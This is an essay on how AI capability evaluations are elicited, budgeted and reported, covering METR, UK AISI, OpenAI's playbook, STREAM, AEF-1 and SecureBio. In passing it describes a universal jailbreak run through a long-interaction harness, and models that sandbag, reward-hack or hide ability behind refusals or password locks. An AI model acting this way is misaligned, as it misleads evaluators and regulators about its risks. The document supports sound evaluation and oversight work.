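Suppose a company tells the EU's AI Office that its new model can't break into a corporate network, citing as evidence that the model failed all 25 hacking tasks in a test. The model could have scored zero because it lacks the ability, but also because it ran out of tokens, had no way to keep notes during a long task, or lost half its instructions to a bug in the test harness.

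A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If the grader is sound and the model didn't cheat, one completed attack shows that the model can carry out such an attack. A failure shows only that it didn't do so with this harness and budget. That limitation matters little to someone choosing between two coding assistants, who may at worst buy the slightly weaker one, but it matters much more when the test is meant to rule out a danger, because after release other people can use the model with better tools, more money and more time. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

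Several documents now describe how to elicit a model's capabilities. They are more specific about what evaluators should try than about how much effort is enough.

### METR's guidelines of 2024

METR wrote its guidelines for tests of whether a model could cause harm by acting on its own. The aim was to estimate the ability that a moderate amount of further work would bring out, without making the evaluator do all that work. The evaluator does some basic elicitation on practice tasks, reads the records of the failures that remain, and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them:

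| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches it and continues the run, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, or fails to use information from earlier in a long task | Leaves the failure in the score, after trying to prevent such failures on the practice tasks |
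| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the practice tasks and leaves what remains |

Counting a refused task as a success can overstate a model's ability, since one that refuses to write a computer worm may also be unable to write it. Erring this way is sensible when an evaluation is meant to rule out a danger, but it would make a comparison between two models unfair.

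METR gave fairly concrete signs that a model's failure is spurious. An attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct the failure. It recurs, mostly in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that tasks are easier than they are. A fix that works for one set of tasks also works for nearly all others. Two assessors using these signs could probably agree on many cases, although METR did not measure how often they would.

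The minimum effort includes training the model at least a little to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The harness must let the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and continue tasks that are too long for its memory. If the evaluator has several versions of the model or harness, the result from the best-performing one counts. The new model shouldn't be noticeably worse than older models at basics such as using the format its tools require.

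The guidelines also guard against a company that wants a low score. Researchers may exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, but not to lower the total score. If the total falls significantly after they exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of manipulation. At the end, researchers explain every imperfect run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

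METR called all this "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using this method, nor confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct or respond to fixes as it expected.

In the companion protocol, METR also set the computing budget for each task at no less than twice the cost of a person's labour on it. For a task that takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, that comes to $4,000. When UK AISI later ran cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, a large budget for the field, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. METR's rule is easy to apply and would still be generous for long tasks. METR defended its limit partly by arguing that agents rarely made good use of much more computing power, which was reasonable in 2024 but has since become less true.

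Current practice at METR is simpler. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and correct spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Afterwards they look for reward hacking and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. As in 2024, METR separates practice tasks from test tasks and treats spurious failures as a category, but its description mentions neither extra training of the model nor a formal declaration.

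### The British checklist

In 2025, UK AISI standardised elicitation across its research teams and released a checklist, which it summarised that July in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. UK AISI treats elicitation as a series of experiments, whereas METR concentrated on interpreting failures.

An experiment needs a baseline. If a model solves 55% of tasks with a new prompt, the researcher needs its score with the old prompt to tell whether the new one helped. The checklist also requires researchers to decide on the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They must keep the data they use to develop a technique separate from the data they use to test it, and consider whether the two sets differ in ways that would affect the result.

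To help the institute's other teams, researchers report their results in a consistent format and include techniques that didn't work, so that nobody wastes time repeating them. These records would also help outsiders, because a report that lists only the most successful prompt doesn't show how many prompts the team tried.

The remaining part of the checklist is about what UK AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. An assessor could confirm from the records that a baseline and a pilot exist, but not that the researchers exhausted the prompting techniques, since there is always another prompt to try.

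UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It treats the more intuitive and creative elements as evolving norms that a working group and the institute's own researchers continue to shape. This seems more honest than a list of approved prompts, which would soon be out of date, but it means the quality of the result depends heavily on who does the elicitation.

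### Three sets of tasks

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will tend to report a score inflated by luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and the evaluator runs each once on the same 100 tasks. With moderate variation between runs (a within-item variance of 0.12), each score has a random error of about 3.5 points, and the highest of the ten is about 5 points too high on average. The evaluator will also have adapted the prompts to the peculiarities of those tasks.

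NAAIMES calls the failure to separate tuning from testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap, an arrangement it credits to UK AISI:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
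- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is complete

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this could mean 3 tasks for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for the reported score. If the model solves 60% of those 25, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/25), or about 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 79%. This standard error is twice what it would be if all 100 tasks were scored. With the same moderate variation between runs, even unlimited repeat runs on the 25 tasks would only reduce it to about 7 points.

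Having fewer test tasks is a more serious problem when the evaluator hopes to show that a model lacks a capability. If the model solves none of 100 independent tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would solve less than about 3% of similar ones under the same conditions. If it solves none of 25, that upper limit is about 11%. A company that follows the suggested percentages on a small benchmark therefore avoids tuning bias but gets a score that is too imprecise for many safety claims.

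NAAIMES addresses part of the problem in a footnote, which explains that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than the percentages. An evaluator with a very large benchmark therefore needn't use most of it for tuning. With 1,000 tasks, one could tune on 100 and keep nearly 900 for testing, for a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 100 tasks, any split leaves few for tuning, for testing or for both. Practising on separate tasks, as METR does, avoids using up test tasks, but it works only if the practice tasks resemble the test.

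NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. According to its glossary, elicitation aims to find the level of ability relevant to the evaluation, which isn't always the model's upper limit. A city testing a parking assistant, for example, wants to know how it will perform with the settings residents will use. However, the guide excludes agentic evaluations, where harness and budget can matter most.

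### Matching the harness to the claim

The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 makes the choice of harness depend on the claim. In condensed form, its table reads:

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do tasks of a certain kind when the setup draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The harness, tools and elicitation guidance; tokens, cost and time; why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
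| One system outperforms another under shared conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared conditions, each system's cost or efficiency in tokens, and known limitations |
| A system's safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness used to carry it out, and the budget or effort allowed |

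A developer that gives its own model a specially adapted harness and its rival's model a plain one may learn how well each combination works, but not which model is better. A plain harness can understate a model's ability. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, periodically summarising earlier work so that the model could continue.

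OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts attacked the same model's safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats safeguards across many requests, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern throughout a long interaction. Testing with single prompts might have missed how useful the jailbreak would be to a determined attacker.

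OpenAI makes the models that these evaluators test, so it benefits from high scores in product comparisons and low scores in tests for dangerous abilities. Its advice to use the strongest setup in capability tests is more credible because it goes against its interest in low scores. Its suggestion of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents deserves more caution, because METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) notes that OpenAI optimised Codex for its own models. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models to include a baseline run with Codex. This can do little harm as an addition to other harnesses, and it resembles the setup many users will have.

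An assessor can check whether a report includes the items in the table's last column, but the phrases "strongest credible" and "a capable user would reasonably use" leave much more room for disagreement. The user could be a teenager, a skilled criminal group or a government, and their budgets would be very different.

### How much the setup changes a score

The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites comes from Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over. Performance rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied the token budget by a given factor. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement, only money for more tokens. On the 32-step network, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. A 59% gain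 would bring that to between 15 and 16 steps.

The harness can matter as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. In OpenAI's terms, the higher score supports a claim about what the model can do under strong elicitation, and the lower one is the right figure for comparing it with other models on the standard setup. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model couldn't do nearly a third of the test.

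Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. They used one simple harness with compaction and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it didn't. The table gives the average gain over the budget that evaluators typically allow, measured from the upper end where that is a range:

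| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
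| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains in software depend partly on the token budget at which measurement starts. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have missed most of that improvement, while one who already allowed 7 million had little to gain from allowing more.

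The scoring also somewhat overstates the models' performance. McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The difference matters little in hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it matters more in medicine, where a patient given conflicting advice has no such way to tell which is right.

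A fixed budget also distorts comparisons over time. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the most difficult ones first, and newer models are better able to solve those. UK AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete narrow cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in this measure was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

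The main evidence on the other side comes from METR, which found that commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did not clearly get more out of a model than METR's own general-purpose harnesses, though many people had assumed they would. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat METR's simple harness in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate one in only 14.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR points out that companies designed these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run without anyone present.

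*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also reports that gains diminish and that performance plateaus in every period of model releases it examined. So a tester can't assume that a more expensive setup will always raise the score, and has to measure the effect for each combination of model, task and harness.

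### When has the evaluator tried enough?

Evaluators cannot show that elicitation was sufficient, because someone may still find an untried prompt or tool that gets a better result, and one such result is enough to show that the earlier elicitation was insufficient. They can realistically aim for evidence that further effort of a stated kind would change little. The documents differ in how thoroughly they cover this.

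METR's guidelines come closest to a stopping rule. The evaluator works through the practice tasks until no spurious failures remain, and then continues until they have either worked on all the major types of failure, or worked on the five most important causes and still see new types appearing. A third party can read the final transcripts and check whether each remaining failure falls under one of the permitted exceptions. But reviewers may disagree about which failures are "major", or whether two of them share a cause. A team that has no good idea for fixing a failure can also honestly classify it as real. The rule shows that the evaluator worked through the visible problems, but METR acknowledges that some improvements, such as a technique that makes a model reason better in general, may not be apparent from its failures.

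Another sign is that the score stops rising as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on this. They double the budget up to the limit and convert the gain to the rate it implies for a tenfold increase:

rate of gain = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Growth counts as weak if the score is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. Two analysts with the same data would reach the same answer, which is rare in this area. By this convention, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of UK AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million.

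However, the number is a descriptive convention, and McFadyen and colleagues don't present it as proof of sufficient elicitation. How easily a curve exceeds it also depends on the size of the benchmark. Their FrontierMath set had 12 tasks with five attempts each, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and puts the curve well above the threshold. On TerminalBench, which had 430 attempts, it takes two late successes to exceed the threshold.

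A more basic difficulty is that a curve can level off because of the harness. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so by the budget test the elicitation was complete. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it for one long one, the share of conversations with at least one answer above the study's median score rose from 50% to 78%. Someone would still have to pick out the best of the ten answers, but the models could evidently do better than the flat curve suggested.

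UK AISI describes another way to choose the budget, proposed by the security company Irregular. The evaluator divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and looks for the budget at which this cost per success is lowest. The method avoids waste, but the most economical budget may be too small to show how often the model can succeed. Suppose that attempts with a small budget cost $2 on average and succeed 20% of the time, while attempts with a large one cost $10 and succeed 40% of the time. The cost per success is $10 with the small budget and $25 with the large one, so the method favours the small budget even though the model succeeds twice as often with the large one. An attacker who stands to gain thousands of dollars from a break-in would willingly pay the higher cost.

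UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising. Until it has a definition, it sometimes reports only that it hasn't reached the limit. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, UK AISI wrote that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and that it expected further gains. OpenAI's playbook similarly treats a score that is still improving as a lower bound. Reporting a lower bound is a good way to describe an unfinished measurement, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the model is safe.

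Evaluators can get stronger evidence by combining several checks, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes with 50% reliability. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Codex and a simple harness with compaction both seemed to do worse than METR's usual harness, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 3 hours 30 minutes, well within the uncertainty of the original figure. None of these checks changed METR's conclusion about the risk.

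Part of the case still depended on OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this and listed it as an assumption. An outside evaluator has little choice, since it can't search a company for techniques the company hasn't mentioned.

In its 2024 protocol, METR asked whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. The best way to find out is to let another team try. METR considered it moderately good evidence if a team at an AI developer worked for a month without achieving much more, but noted that the team might just have been unlucky. The result also depends on the second team's skill, and few evaluators have the resources to do the work twice. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests an easier check, in which the team that tests for a dangerous ability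 also runs its harness on a well-known general benchmark such as SWE-bench. A poor score there would be a warning, but a good one would be less informative because a harness that suits software repair may not suit biology.

Only one of the checks uses a model whose hidden ability the evaluator already knows. Researchers can train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. An elicitation team then tries to raise the model's score without the password, and the best score it reaches can be compared with the unlocked model's. METR suggested this as a possible test of the whole procedure but didn't require it. Ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than ability that an ordinary model happens not to show.

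Because no check settles the matter, METR's protocol adds a safety margin. Evaluators raise the measured score to allow for later improvements in elicitation, then compare the result with the danger threshold. The size of the margin is again a matter of judgment and can easily be too small. If evaluators had measured a 2-hour limit on cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens and multiplied it by four, they would have allowed for 8 hours, but UK AISI's estimate reached 14 hours when only the token budget was increased.

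## What evaluation reports must disclose

Readers outside an AI company usually know an evaluation only through its report. A report might give a score of 47% on a test of laboratory biology and conclude that the model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know how human experts score on the test, whether the model refused any questions, and who or what graded the answers. Companies publish such results in model reports (also called "system cards"), which they usually release with new models. Two standards from 2025 set out what testers should disclose. STREAM covers the evaluation itself, and AEF-1 mainly covers the outside organisation that runs it.

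### The 28 criteria of STREAM

STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include staff of METR, Stanford, the research organisation GovAI, and SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues started from an earlier checklist by one of the team. The three lead authors each extended it separately, merged their drafts, and then revised the merged version after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological ("ChemBio") capabilities, although the authors think much of it would suit other fields, such as cybersecurity.

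| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test concerns; scores that would rule the capability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of items; how the answer key was made and checked; details of the human or automated graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools and budget |
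| Model performance | 3 | Mean or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; predictions; time allowed for interpretation; notable disagreements |

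No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, and the baseline criteria include alternatives too. For example, 23 criteria apply to a test with an automated grader and a human baseline, and 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline.

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a list of further details for "full credit". A report gets 1 point if it fully satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it provides only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. The information must be in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives the scores of human experts but the company's report doesn't repeat them, the company gets no credit for them. This rule prevents a company from scattering important details across several documents.

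STREAM also includes a three-page template for companies to fill in and a model answer for each criterion. Many of the model answers are only a few sentences long, so reporting a test takes little work compared with running it.

The criterion on ruling a capability in or out is one of the most useful. In the example answer, the evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of novices with some or all of a science degree, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A higher score calls for further tests. A company that does this can't decide what a score means after seeing it. But a company that chose its threshold afterwards can also get full credit if it says so, because the criterion only requires the report to state when the threshold was chosen.

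### One criterion, four disclosures

Many ChemBio tests ask for written answers, which another AI model then grades. One criterion concerns whether the evaluator checked this automated grader against human experts or another grader. The table applies the marking rules to four imaginary disclosures:

| Disclosure | Points |
|---|---|
| "An AI model graded the answers." | 0 |
| "We checked the grader against three experts with PhDs in microbiology." | 0.5 |
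| "We checked the grader against three experts with PhDs in microbiology on a random 10% of the answers. The average correlation was about 0.8." | 1 |
| "We didn't check the grader, because we had no time to recruit experts." | 1 |

The first disclosure is weak because readers can't tell whether anyone checked the grader. The third, which follows the model answer, is much better because it gives the experts' qualifications, the share of answers they graded and how well they agreed with the grader. Two assessors would probably give all four disclosures the same marks.

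The last one gets full credit because the rules accept a brief explanation in place of a check. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, since readers now know to be cautious about the score. But a report can get full marks on this criterion even if nobody has tested the grader.

Even the strong disclosure omits the average difference between the experts' grades and the automated grader's, which would show whether the grader is too lenient overall. Its figure of 0.8 is a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of grades agree on the order of the answers. If experts give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and the automated grader gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every grade is a point too high. The model answer adds that the experts found no egregious errors, but they might not consider a small, consistent leniency egregious.

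### The reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports with STREAM, a standard they had all helped write. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. The companies had released them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little about ChemBio tests to compare.

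For most benchmarks, two of the researchers independently marked each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one initially marked the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

No report met close to all of the criteria for any benchmark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risks. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Because the companies omitted different things, the best examples from all the reports together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully.

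Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments, but they reported their results differently. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by copying a competitor's practice.

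All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The lack of examples matters most for private benchmarks. Anthropic, for instance, described one as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of making them. Readers couldn't tell whether these questions tested textbook facts or the kind of planning that a real attacker would find difficult.

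Reed and colleagues also show how a missing baseline limits what readers can conclude. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which shows that the model had improved but not whether its ability was worrying. When the researchers added human scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, in which they had to select every correct statement, while the model had only to choose one answer. Reed and colleagues mention this in a caption, but a reader who looked only at the chart's bars would overestimate the model. A baseline can therefore mislead if the report doesn't explain how people took the test.

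The study covers only three reports, on models that their makers have since replaced several times. The researchers also say that marking unavoidably involved some subjective judgment, and that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their marks, despite efforts to make STREAM consistent. Those efforts included having five people mark two reports with a near-final version and then clarifying the wording.

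### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

A company could fill in the STREAM template perfectly for a test by an outside evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, disclosure of methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information, and includes a checklist for the evaluator. Five of its 26 authors also helped write STREAM.

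AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Where relevant, evaluators should also get information such as the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), internal test results and known vulnerabilities. "Sufficient" and "relevant" leave a lot to judgment. A more exact recommendation is that evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) if the company's customers can.

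The rules on conflicts of interest are more concrete, but Bak-Coleman argues that they have gaps. The company under test must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The rules don't explicitly forbid control by a competitor, though the evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor owns in it. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a competitor with a stake in an evaluator could gain from a harsh assessment of the company under test.

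AEF-1's question on employment covers only current jobs, whereas scientific journals normally ask about recent ones too. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could easily adopt a fixed period like this, and assessors would apply it consistently. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator should mention a recent job at the company anyway. The gap matters more when an evaluator answers only the specific questions.

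The evaluator's hope of being invited back is a harder problem, because the company decides who gets access to its next model and no disclosure form can change that. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as a lopsided power dynamic. In its open letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ, which would make it more difficult to reward a friendly evaluator unnoticed. The letter also goes further than AEF-1 by opposing ownership or governance of evaluators by any frontier AI company, including a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that rotating evaluators can reduce the bias that comes from familiarity over repeated engagements.

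### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published how it follows the standard. Before a release, it tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and requests a version without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public report. The company sees the report before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds information that could help someone cause harm. To decide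 what to withhold, it uses an existing set of biological requests that models should refuse, consults people outside the organisation, or does both.

Whenever SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. Readers can't see what is missing, but they know whether the published evidence is enough to support the conclusions.

Other practices go beyond AEF-1 and protect the test itself. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have seen them in training. SecureBio also adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make it possible to find leaked tasks, and gives companies only overall results so they can't train their models to pass particular tasks.

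That last practice conflicts with NIST's draft, which encourages evaluators to share results for individual items. Outsiders need those results to compare two models item by item or to look for broken tasks. SecureBio gives up some of that scrutiny to keep its tests usable. This seems the right choice for a private test of dangerous knowledge, provided that someone outside SecureBio can examine the item-level results when a serious decision depends on them.

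### Levels of access under the EU Code

Under the EU Code of Practice, companies must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that would make this more definite. They base them on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
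| Access to the model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters switched on or off | Fine-tuning, probabilities of each output token, control over how the model picks words | The model's internal activity, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in and missing from the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Detailed description of the company's test methods, tool and sampling settings | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
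| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Corresponding term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The first level might suit a small update to an existing model, the second a new model with much greater abilities, and the third a release decision that depends on the test. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could offer the second level now, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain.

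The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the text differently. Common practice also falls short of "best practice" on time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs.

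Limited access can make a validity check impossible, however carefully the evaluator follows a checklist. Suppose an evaluator can use only the public version of a model. The model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the remaining 60 correctly. Without its safeguards, it might have answered anywhere from none to all of the refused questions correctly, so its score could be between 45% and 85%. STREAM has a place to report the 40 refusals, but reporting them doesn't narrow the range. To narrow it, the evaluator would need a version without safeguards or a successful way around them.

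Contamination raises a similar difficulty. Knowing which topics the company excluded from the training data isn't enough to determine whether a particular benchmark was in it; someone has to search the data. Charnock and colleagues include controlled searches only in their most comprehensive level of disclosure. Evaluators without that access can get indirect evidence from a comparison with held-out tasks, like SecureBio's, but only if the test has a suitable held-out set.

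Sandbagging is harder still, because a model's written reasoning may or may not reveal that it is deliberately failing. Access to the model's internal activity gives evaluators more ways to look for hidden abilities. The evidence that this helps comes mostly from models whose internals anyone can inspect, and Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators had not yet piloted such access on closed models.

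More access to a model can also reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Estimating how likely a model is to choose the right option on a multiple-choice question normally requires asking it many times, but one query may be enough if the evaluator can read the probability of each option. Reading the probabilities is less useful for models that reason at length before they answer, because the final probabilities then depend on the reasoning in that run.

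European regulators may get broader access to models than private evaluators. The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to a comment by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, a draft EU act specifies that these tools include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the company's employees have. The institute supports this because some serious risks can't be found by querying a model from outside. If the EU adopts the rule, the Commission could run checks that outside evaluators still need the company's permission to run.

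### What evaluators should keep secret

The details that help readers judge a ChemBio test can also help someone misuse a model. A full description of how testers bypassed a safeguard is good evidence that they tried hard, but attackers can also follow it. Giving evaluators access to a model creates similar risks before anything is published. For example, evaluators who can read token probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's design, and a leak could expose weaknesses in its filters.

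One response is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum has taken this approach in its preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety tests. STREAM and SecureBio's practices imply a similar division:

| Who can read it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Number of questions, scores, uncertainty, graders' qualifications |
| Everyone, with parts removed | An example question without the name of the pathogen or the laboratory steps |
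| An independent third party, such as a government institute | Methods for defeating safeguards, sensitive details of elicitation |
| Only the evaluator | Held-out tasks |

Under STREAM, a company loses no points for withholding sensitive details if it shares them with an independent third party and includes that party's statement about them in the report. For example, a government institute might confirm that the company's elicitation was thorough. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers have to trust the third party's competence and independence, which AEF-1 tries to secure. The company's security rules can weaken that independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility.

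The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it concerns, and the contexts to which the results apply. UK AISI describes the article as arguing for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators withhold sensitive material such as data on weapons and cyberattacks or insights into jailbreaks. Keeping such datasets private also protects them from contamination.

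This means that whoever wants to withhold something must justify doing so, which seems right, because a company can easily describe an embarrassing detail as a dangerous one. It also implies that most of STREAM should be uncontroversial, since attackers learn nothing useful from the number of questions or the width of a confidence interval. Even an example question needn't be a problem, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the evaluator can remove dangerous parts, and publishing one question creates far less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark.

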